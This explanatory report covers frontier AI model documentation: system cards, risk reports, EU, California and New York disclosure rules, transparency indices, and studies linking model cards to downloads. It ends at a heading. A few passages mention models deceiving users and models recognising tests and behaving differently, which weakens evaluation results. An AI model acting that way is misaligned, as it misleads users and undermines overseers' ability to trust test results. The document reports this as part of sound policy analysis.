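# Frontier AI model documentation: what readers gain from it and what it costs safety teams

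## What do frontier AI developers publish about their models, and for whom?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, write documents describing what each model can do, how they tested it, what harm it could cause and which safeguards they have put around it. They publish some of these documents on their websites on release day and give others only to a regulator or a business customer. For years the companies decided for themselves what to write. The European Union began to require some documents in August 2025 and California in January 2026, and New York will do so on January 1, 2027.

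These documents are among the few ways outsiders can learn how a model behaves before they depend on it. But writing them may take time from safety research, because it requires people who know the safety tests well. Whether the documents are worth that time depends on who reads them and what those readers do differently as a result.

### From model card to risk report

The oldest of these documents is the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed that anyone releasing a trained machine learning model should attach a record of one to two pages. They objected that organizations were adopting models for hiring, policing and medicine with no way of knowing where the models failed, and that the failures were discovered only after they had harmed people. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found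 that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She later helped show that such systems made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women.

The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions that might affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The quantitative analyses matter most. They break results down by group, and by combinations such as age and sex, because a model with a good average can still perform badly for one group. The two sample cards covered a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a developer might be unable to describe its training data, and they did not want the card to force developers to reveal proprietary training techniques.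 Developers and lawmakers have argued over this leeway ever since.

A page of error rates covers most of what can go wrong with a smile detector, but a model that writes software, answers questions about biology and operates a computer on its own needs a longer document, which developers call a system card. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, and frontier releases now usually come with one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, opens with evaluations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that particular dangerous capabilities require. It also covers alignment risk, roughly the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. A later Anthropic card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports a series of hacking tests and cites external testing by METR, an independent evaluation group.

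The developer writes the system card, using some results from outside testers, and may edit it after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated June 9, and the company listed corrections to it two days later. Some charts had the wrong model's name, and the card had left out an outside group's contribution to one of the tests. The card is 319 pages long, and a specialist reviewer admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts of it.

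A system card comes with a model release. A risk report comes out periodically and covers the overall risk from a company's models, including those that only its own staff use. The company writes both, and they overlap. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from alignment problems from "very low" to "low". The card used only one sentence to explain that Anthropic was more uncertain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, and it referred readers to the company's August 2026 Risk Report for the discussion.

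### What the EU requires

European law covers smaller models than the American laws do. Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, puts the lower limit at 10^23 computing operations in training. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes "systemic risk" and adds duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and enforcement powers follow a year later. Models that were already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

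The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires three documents about the model, besides a policy on copyright:

- Technical documentation, which the provider keeps up to date and hands over when the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these models) or a national authority requests it.
- Information for "downstream providers", meaning companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems.
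- A public summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models escape the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

Two annexes set the minimum contents. The regulator's list, in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, its design choices, the origin of its training data, the computing used and the energy consumed. For models with systemic risk, it adds evaluation strategies and results, and a description of any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The list for application builders, in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, is shorter and does not mention evaluation results. Article 53 separately requires that the information builders receive give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, but the law lets the provider judge,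 in the first instance, how much evidence that takes.

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to make these duties concrete. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. CSET reported at the time that OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported the Code and that Meta would not sign.

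The Code contains two documents, the much lighter of which is the Model Documentation Form, a template that combines the items from both annexes, except the extra ones for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, each item on the form is labelled with its intended recipient. The AI Office gets its items only on request, and must state a legal basis and a purpose. Downstream providers can ask for additional information they need, and the signatory normally has 14 days to answer. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing the form's contents but does not require them to.

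The Model Report is the more demanding document and applies only to models with systemic risk. The drafters expected about 5 to 15 companies to face these obligations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A system card mostly reports results, but in a Model Report the signatory must also justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, state the safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report must include the relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, any available reports from external evaluators, the limits of each safety measure, and an outline of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

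Signatories must give the AI Office this report by the time they place the model on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. They can deliver it up to 15 business days late if they first send an interim report and the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith. They must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with exceptions such as when a stronger model is less than a month away. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET called this limited disclosure a significant loss for public scrutiny. That seems right, because the report is the most thorough safety document that any of these rules produces, and only the AI Office is sure to receive it.

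### What California and New York require

California's law, SB 53, covers fewer companies and makes more information public. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer whose corporate group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year counts as "large" and has extra duties.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and output types it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its own published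 safety framework. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

A system card or model card that contains these items counts as the transparency report, so SB 53 required little new writing at release from companies that already published system cards. The seven basic items fit on one page and the statute sets no length for the summaries, so the law does not require most of a 319-page card. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to read drafts closely.

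The confidential part of SB 53 concerns models used inside the company, which may be more capable than any it sells. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but this was changed to confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The clause covers any assessments a developer makes but does not require it to make them. The law requires assessments indirectly, because a large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it assesses and manages risk from internal use.

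The same rule in SB 53 can make a voluntary document mandatory, because a company that commits to periodic risk reports in its framework must then produce them.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it did not require a transparency report, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments of March 2026 removed the ban and added California's reporting duties.

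Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's comparison, describes the two states' transparency reports as identical, and the text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bears this out item by item. As in California, the risk summaries fall on large developers alone; the Future of Privacy Forum's summary wrongly extends them to every frontier developer. The differences lie mostly in what the state receives and can demand:

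- The new office within New York's Department of Financial Services must agree to any departure from the three-month schedule for summaries of internal-use risk, whereas in California the developer simply gives notice of its schedule.
- The New York office can pass those summaries to other government bodies at its discretion.
- Large developers must also file a disclosure statement on their ownership and contacts, and renew it at least every two years.
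- The office can consider adding reporting or publication requirements by regulation, so the two regimes could drift apart again.

The main documents compare as follows.

| Document | Voluntary or required | Who receives it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Voluntary | Anyone | Yes |
| System card | Voluntary as a format; can satisfy the California and New York release duties | Anyone | Yes |
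| Risk report | Voluntary, unless the company's own framework promises it | Depends on the company; Anthropic refers readers of its system cards to its own | At the company's choice |
| EU technical documentation (Article 53, Annex XI) | Required | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| EU information for downstream providers (Article 53, Annex XII) | Required | Companies building the model into their systems | Not required |
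| EU summary of training content (Article 53) | Required | Anyone | Yes |
| Model Documentation Form (EU Code) | Optional template for signatories | AI Office on request; downstream providers | Encouraged only |
| Model Report (EU Code) | Commitment for signatories, for models with systemic risk | AI Office | Summary, only where necessary |
| Frontier AI framework (SB 53; RAISE Act from 2027) | Required of large developers | Anyone | Yes, with redactions |
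| Transparency report (SB 53; RAISE Act from 2027) | Required of all frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones | Anyone | Yes, with redactions |
| Summary of internal-use risk (SB 53) | Required of large developers | California Office of Emergency Services | No |
| Summary of internal-use risk (RAISE Act, from 2027) | Required of large developers | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | No |
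| Disclosure statement (RAISE Act, from 2027) | Required of large developers | The same New York office | Only the list of filers |

### The intended readers

In their original proposal for model cards, Mitchell and colleagues listed the intended readers and a use for each. Software developers could design products around a model's weaknesses, organizations could decide whether to adopt it, and policymakers could see how it might fail people. People affected by a model's outputs might use a card to pursue remedies. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that such documentation serves practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. A rejected job applicant, for example, seems unlikely to work through a system card.

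For frontier models, six kinds of reader matter most, and each has at least one decision that a document could plausibly alter.

- **Application builders** decide whether a model needs an extra filter or a human check before they put it in front of customers.
- **Buyers** choose between competing models, or decide not to adopt one for a sensitive task.
- **Researchers** pick which reported result to replicate or challenge.
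- **Journalists and independent writers** decide whether something in a document deserves public attention, as Willison (2026) did with a Claude Fable 5 safeguard that Anthropic then walked back.
- **Regulators** decide whether to ask for more. Under the EU Code, for example, the AI Office can request further samples from an evaluation.
- **The developer's own staff** decide whether to release the model, delay it or add a safeguard first.

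A buyer wants to compare two models on one page, while a regulator wants the raw samples. If a developer publishes one long public card for both, each has to search for the part they need.

### How to count the value and the cost

A document's information value is the expected improvement in its readers' decisions, compared with not having it. An example with two invented banks:

*Bank A will keep its current model whatever the system card contains, so the card has no information value for Bank A, even if every figure in it is correct.*
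*Bank B will cancel its order if the card reveals that the model leaks customer data under attack, so the same card has value for Bank B.*

Bank B's card has expected value even if it turns out to be reassuring, because a bad result would have changed the decision. If Bank B sees a 5% chance of a bad result, and cancelling in that case would save it $2 million, a reliable card is worth $100,000 to it before anyone reads it. Counting only cancelled orders would therefore understate the value of the documents. Downloads and page views would be a poor measure of that value, since Bank A might download the card too.

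On the other side there are two costs and a consequence:

- **Write-up cost** is the staff time that goes into drafting, checking and clearing a document.
- **Evaluation cost** is the staff time and computing that go into the tests themselves.
- **Displacement** is the technical safety work left undone because the people who would do it are working on documents.

The estimated burden of documentation can change by a large factor depending on whether it includes testing, writing up the results, or only the safety research that the writing displaces. Suppose a company spends 2,000 staff hours testing a model and 400 hours writing up the results, and that safety researchers put in 150 of those 400 hours. (These figures are made up.) If the company would have run the tests anyway, scrapping the document saves only the 400 hours of writing. It frees at most 150 hours for safety research, and fewer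 if managers give the researchers other work. The remaining 250 hours belong to lawyers, editors and others, and are a real expense, but they displace no technical safety work. Any displaced research hours are already part of the 400, so adding them to the total would count them twice.

In practice, testing and writing are harder to separate. Some tests are run only to fill a section of a report, so the work they take should be counted as part of producing the document. Others would be required even without the document. The EU AI Act, for example, separately requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, so dropping the Model Report would not remove that work. The same distinction applies to benefits. When a developer finds a dangerous flaw in testing and fixes it before release, the benefit comes from the test, and it should be credited to the document only if the developer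 would not have run that test otherwise.

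## How complete and comparable are the documents?

A buyer can act on a fact about a model only if the developer has disclosed it, and can compare two models only if both developers measured the same thing. Researchers have studied both completeness and comparability, mostly by counting words, topics or checklist items. They found that leading developers publish far more about some subjects than others, and that outsiders can repeat almost none of the safety tests.

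### How long are they?

In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, written for the newsletter Free Systems, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards to see whether a frontier model's documentation could fit on a trading card. The collection totals about 476,000 words. Its system cards average about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's are the longest.

At 240 words a minute, a normal pace for non-fiction, an average system card takes just over two hours to read and the whole set takes about 33 hours. Most people would need longer because they would stop at tables and unfamiliar tests. The documents also vary in length. Twenty-two documents of average system-card length would come to about 675,000 words, more than the set contains, so at least seven of the 22 must be something shorter. The longest OpenAI card in the collection, for GPT-6 Astra, has 28,000 words according to Free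 Systems' *Model Cards*, which is below the system-card average.

Page counts show a similar gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* lists the lengths of OpenAI's cards and puts Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 at more than 200 pages. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar length for that pair of models.

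| Card | Year | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 60 |
| OpenAI o1 | 2024 | 52 |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 2025 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 60 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2025 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 27 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2026 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | Over 200 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2026 | 319 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | Over 200 |

The five-page GPT-5.1 card is an addendum to the GPT-5 card, so a reader needs both. Even a long card can leave out basic facts. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the longest in the table, but Anthropic did not disclose the models' size, architecture, training data or training methods, as the DeepLearning.AI news item *Behold Mythos!* pointed out.

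The documents' names don't show what they contain either. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic use "system card" for a report on a frontier model, while most of Meta's 22 system cards explained how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show people. Microsoft calls its nearest equivalent a Transparency Note.

### How much do they cover?

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) is the most automated attempt to measure coverage. It uses a list of items worth 100 points in total. Safety evaluations are worth 25 points, critical risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks are worth 20, and training data and basic model details are worth 15 each. The other 25 points cover intended use, inputs and outputs, hardware and energy, and risk mitigations.

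For each item, a program searches the web for public documents about the model. Three language models then independently label the item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent in those documents, and the majority label decides the score. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The largest gap concerned tests of whether a model deceives its users, where developers lost 148 of 200 possible points (4 for each of the 50 models). They lost 124 of 200 points on hallucinations (invented facts) and 116 of 200 on child safety. Mamirov and colleagues also read the documents for five frontier models and 100 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings, so even readers who know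 what they need may have trouble finding it.

The Atlas scores warrant some caution. The researchers set the weights by their own judgement, giving 7 points for a description of the training dataset and 1 for the results of red teaming, in which testers attack the model. Mamirov and colleagues refer to 23 subsections but list 36. They also report no comparison between the language models' labels and human ratings, so readers can't tell how often the labels count a passing remark as a real disclosure.

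The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses human scorers and stricter criteria. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing and labor used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about misuse. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their corrections and new disclosures raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

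The average final score was 41. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, and none of the three is usually counted among frontier developers. IBM estimated that one of its Granite models cost $10 million in total to build, far less than a frontier model. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. (Wan and colleagues also give Anthropic's score as 43 in one passage, but 46 fits their published average.) The breakdown is more informative than the totals:

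| Company | Acquiring training data | Computing used | Capabilities | Risks | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 33% | 11% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 22% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| xAI | 0% | 11% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 80% |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a fair amount about risks and safeguards but almost nothing about what went into their models. Some categories contain only four or five indicators, so a single disclosure can move that category's score by 20 or 25 percentage points.

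Capability scores were low even though 12 of the 13 companies published capability results, because only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. Disclosure on risk was worse. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, and only IBM made such a test repeatable. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model can do well on questions it was trained on.

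xAI's results show how much a completeness score depends on the scorer. The company got about 80% in the Atlas and 14 out of 100 in the Index. Part of the difference is timing: the Index scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the later card for Grok 4.1. The criteria differ too, since the Atlas gives 45 of its 100 points to safety topics and the Index spreads its points over business matters such as usage statistics and the cost of training.

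But I would not put it all down to that — the Atlas is probably too generous.

Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's score of 80% in 2025. Wan and colleagues also tried an AI agent as a search assistant. It found many disclosures that the researchers had missed, but it also returned passages that only looked relevant. People with expertise had to tell the two apart, and the Atlas has no such human check.

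### Has disclosure got worse?

The Index average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The method changed both times, so the three averages are not directly comparable.

In 2023 the Foundation Model Transparency Index used public information that its researchers gathered themselves. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, through which each company published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. The 2025 edition kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones and added 55. Many indicators became harder to satisfy. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for.

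The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic and Mistral had written their own reports in 2024, but the researchers had to compile them in 2025. One company that declined told the researchers its team was too busy. A score therefore partly measures how much effort a company puts into the Index.

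Part of the 17-point drop in the average reflects a real decline in disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. However, the size of the drop is not a reliable measure of how much less companies disclosed overall.

The Index is also slow. It took a year to produce, and OpenAI's score is based on o3. By the end of the month the results came out, OpenAI had followed o3 with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

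### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually publish a model card, but it is often incomplete. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, 376 had safety-specific fields and 106 had a policy on acceptable use.

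Chae and colleagues measured safety content by searching for keywords from a US government list of AI risks. Terms related to information security appeared for 288 models, and terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for 256. A keyword is weak evidence that a developer tested anything, and Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections contain only a warning that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing a test or an observed failure.

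Across 500 models, popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a model's card covered. Who developed the model mattered much more. Most of these models are not frontier models, but the result suggests that user demand alone does not produce fuller cards.

### What evidence supports the claims?

Checklists record whether a topic appears. Khuu and colleagues asked the harder question of what OpenAI claims in the GPT-5 card and what evidence it offers for each claim. Two annotators identified 74 claims about the model's capabilities or about threats OpenAI said it had reduced. They then worked out what requirement each claim was meant to satisfy, and settled disagreements with a third expert. This produced 22 requirements, none of which OpenAI had written down in that form. The meetings alone took about 10 hours for the 60-page card.

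The evidence was very uneven. Of the 74 claims, 29 concerned chemical and biological capabilities and only one concerned fairness. For fairness, OpenAI reported results on BBQ, a bias benchmark, without defining what fairness meant or for whom. On emotional dependence, it described research it planned to do, which outsiders cannot check.

Even the best-covered topic had gaps. OpenAI discusses chemical and biological risks together, but Khuu and colleagues found much more testing behind the biological claims. The case for chemical safety depended on one threshold assessment and on the model's safeguards working as intended. OpenAI also cited a campaign with 12 independent PhD experts without naming them or explaining why it withheld their names.

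This method involves a lot of interpretation. One of the 22 requirements is that GPT-5 should "maximize its self-improvement capabilities", although OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a potential danger. The study also covers only one card. Its finding that claims are hard to trace to evidence is more convincing than its exact counts.

The evidence is spread over several documents, which is part of the difficulty. To interpret OpenAI's thresholds, a reader needs its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic similarly supported its view of the model's alignment risk partly by pointing to its earlier assessment of Fable 5.

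### Checking one safety claim

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behavior, such as deceiving users or helping them misuse the model. It said the level was similar to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, and referred readers to the system card for the full assessment. How much of what Anthropic reported could an outsider check?

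The result comes from testing Mythos 5. Anthropic inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because it uses the same underlying model with extra safeguards. The inference is reasonable, but at release only selected partners could use Mythos 5. Customers could test Fable 5, but they would be measuring the model and its safeguards together. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that access to both models was temporarily suspended on June 12, three days after the date on the card, following a US export-control directive.

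An outsider can read Anthropic's description of the assessment and judge whether the test situations resemble their own use, but cannot confirm that the company ran the test as described. Anthropic has had to correct mistakes in the card, including one about the effort level (how much reasoning the model was set to do) at which Fable 5 had performed best on an unrelated business simulation. Models can also sometimes recognize a test and behave differently in it, which even a perfect description would not prevent. As Campsie and colleagues note, Anthropic has warned that this reduces confidence in its results.

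Readers can check "similar to Opus 4.8" against Anthropic's chart, but "low" is a judgement, and the announcement doesn't say how much misaligned behavior would have been too much. In Anthropic's separate ratings of alignment risk, the label can stay the same even when the risk rises. Anthropic rated Fable 5 "very low", and three weeks later it gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same rating while stating that its risk was higher than that of previous Sonnet models.

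Anthropic published a chart of overall levels, but an outsider would need the test conversations, the grading instructions and the score for each conversation to recompute it. Wan and colleagues found no repeatable risk test for Claude 4, the Anthropic model they scored. Companies have a reason to withhold some of this material, because detailed tests for dangerous capabilities could help people misuse a model. The AI Office can see more of it than the public can, because the EU Code's Model Reports include samples.

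An outsider can check that Anthropic's text matches its chart, and can test the product Anthropic sells. But they have to trust the company, or an external evaluator with better access, on whether the chart is accurate.

### Same benchmark, different test

Campsie and colleagues found that companies often run benchmarks with the same name under different conditions, so the scores are harder to compare than they look. Companies may use different versions of a benchmark, run only some of its tasks, allow different tools, or let the model reason for longer. They may also use different scaffolding, the software that lets a model take actions and try again.

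Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes a table of scores measured under different conditions. One computer-use score covers only part of an offline version of the test. Another score is marked "high effort", and another is for a model with access to tools. Anthropic ran its own recent models with safeguards on unless it noted otherwise, which could lower a score if a safeguard blocks a legitimate task.

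The scoring rule can even change which model ranks first. The same table reports results on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, both as a percentage against a grading rubric and as an Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons. The model with the best rubric score, 66.1%, has an Elo rating of 1785. Another model has a rubric score of 61.2% but a higher Elo rating, 1800, so a company could truthfully claim first place for either one.

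Training data can make scores hard to compare in a less visible way. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Opus 4.5, which had included results on the public test questions of a puzzle benchmark called ARC-AGI-1. The card had stated that the model trained only on the public training questions, but the model had also trained on the public test questions. Anthropic replaced the chart of those results with scores on a semi-private set that the model had not trained on. Without that correction, a reader could have compared Opus 4.5's score on the public test questions with the score of a model that had not trained on them.

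When several models score close to 100% on a test, a one-point gap may reflect the test settings more than any difference between the models. Developers then move to harder tests, and readers can no longer compare new models with older ones.

### Does a more complete document help more?

A low score on an index shows a limit on what readers can learn, since they can't use missing information, but a high score is much less informative. For example, Bank B, the invented buyer from the previous section, wants to know whether a model leaks customer data under attack. The Index would award the same point for publishing risk tests whether or not the tests covered leaks, and regardless of the results.

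Some indirect evidence suggests that buyers want fuller documents. The three top companies in the Index all sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks. But the sample includes only four such companies, and the fourth, Amazon, scored 39. The download figures from Hugging Face suggest the opposite. Neither study observed anyone reading a card and making a decision.

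Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that transparency should start with the readers and the decisions they face. Wallace works at the Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope consults for it. Their example is Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report, which describes real cases of misuse so that governments, security teams and other developers can recognize similar attacks, and which could help a security team stop one. In the Index, disclosing misuse incidents earns one point, the same as disclosing how much water the company used to train the model.

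## Do developers and buyers use the documents to choose and deploy models?

Some developers and buyers do, but probably fewer than the effort spent on the documents would suggest. In the closest thing to an experiment, researchers wrote fuller cards for two batches of small open models in 2022. Downloads rose for one batch and barely changed for the other. Interview studies suggest that practitioners often skim a card and then ask a colleague. Some buyers now ask vendors for documents, but it is much harder to establish whether any buyers read them. Almost all of this evidence concerns models and documents far smaller than those of Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

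### What happened when 42 models got fuller cards

Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models on October 1, 2022. About 43% of them had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Cards may attract users, or people who build useful models may also tend to describe them.

To separate the two, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, picked models from the site's 5,000 most downloaded that dated from 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote new cards for 42 of them, which averaged about 600 words and 40 minutes of work each. The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of November 7, 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the uploads, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left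 unchanged.

Liang and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, because a simple before-and-after comparison would include the effects of anything else that changed downloads that month. They first divided each model's weekly downloads by its own earlier average, so that every model starts at 1 and very popular models don't dominate the result. They then subtracted the change in the comparison group from the change in the group with new cards. With invented numbers, if the group with new cards goes from 1 to 1.25 and the comparison group goes from 1 to 1.05, the estimated effect is 0.20, or 20% of earlier downloads. The method assumes that downloads would have changed by the same amount in both groups if nobody had written any cards.

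| Batch | Models given cards | Change in downloads, new cards | Change in downloads, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% (+0.5% to +4.4%) |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change |

The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals. The difference between the groups in the second batch has a p-value of 0.01, so if cards had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 1% of the time. Testing two batches makes it more likely that one will show a large gap by chance, but the difference in the second batch is still statistically significant after the usual correction for this.

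The cards made no visible difference in the first batch, though, which was the larger of the two. Across all 42 models, the average increase was about 12%, before subtracting any change in the comparison group. The 16 models in the second batch account for almost nine-tenths of that increase. With so few models, two or three whose numbers rose sharply for unrelated reasons could explain much of the result.

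Thanksgiving doesn't explain much about the first batch's result, although Liang and colleagues suggest that a holiday drop in downloads, unrelated to the cards' content, may have hidden an effect. The holiday fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it should have affected both batches. The comparison group should also account for a drop like this. The researchers describe the effect as moderate and recommend larger randomized studies.

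### What a download can and can't show

If the 29% increase in downloads is real, a fuller card could have caused it by explaining how to run the model, reassuring visitors that someone maintains it, helping people find it through the site's search, or telling readers about the model's limits. The experiment changed the whole card at once, so it can't show which part mattered.

The usual contents of the cards give some reason to doubt that safety information was the main attraction. Of the 32,111 cards on the site, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation.

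Downloads are also an imperfect measure of a safety document's value, because an honest warning should sometimes reduce them. If Bank B, the invented buyer from earlier, read about the leak and cancelled its order, that would count against the card in a study like this one. If a new card persuaded ten hobbyists to try a model and one hospital to avoid it, downloads would rise, but the hospital's decision might be the card's most valuable effect.

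### Popular models have longer cards

A much larger and more recent study found the same association between cards and downloads, though without an experiment. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, collected data from Hugging Face on February 28, 2026, when it hosted about 2.67 million public models. They removed models that were very new, were very small or had fewer than two likes, leaving 66,909, and compared the top 10% by monthly downloads with the bottom 80%.

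The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the unpopular group. Ranking models by likes instead gave medians of 483 and 240 words. Cards for popular models also had more code examples and more links to papers and source code.

The two groups overlap more than the medians suggest. If you picked one popular and one unpopular model at random, the popular one would have the longer card about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the groups apart from 26 features of each model. It scored 0.861 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Card length was the most important feature, but scrambling it lowered the score by only 0.035.

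None of this shows that longer model cards attract users. A company with plenty of staff can train a better model, advertise it and write a longer card. Popular models may also have longer cards because developers expand them in response to users' questions. Wu and colleagues did not control for most of a developer's reputation, and they say their findings are not causal.

The finding also seems to conflict with Chae and colleagues, who found almost no link between a model's popularity and how much its card covered. But their sample included only models that are popular by the site's standards, and they measured topics covered, whereas Wu and colleagues counted words. Code examples can make a card much longer without adding a new topic.

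Another weakness of download counts is that they include automated requests from scripts and applications. Rankings by downloads and by likes correlated only moderately (0.36). Removing the 1% most-downloaded models barely changed the main results, so a few heavily automated models don't explain the pattern. Automated requests spread across thousands of ordinary models might still partly explain it.

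For safety, the most important gap is that none of the features Wu and colleagues measured shows whether a card discusses risks or limitations. They looked more closely at 18 popular cards and found a code example in 17. A keyword check found something about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. They drew no matching sample of unpopular cards, so it is unclear whether such passages are more common in popular ones.

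### What practitioners do with a card

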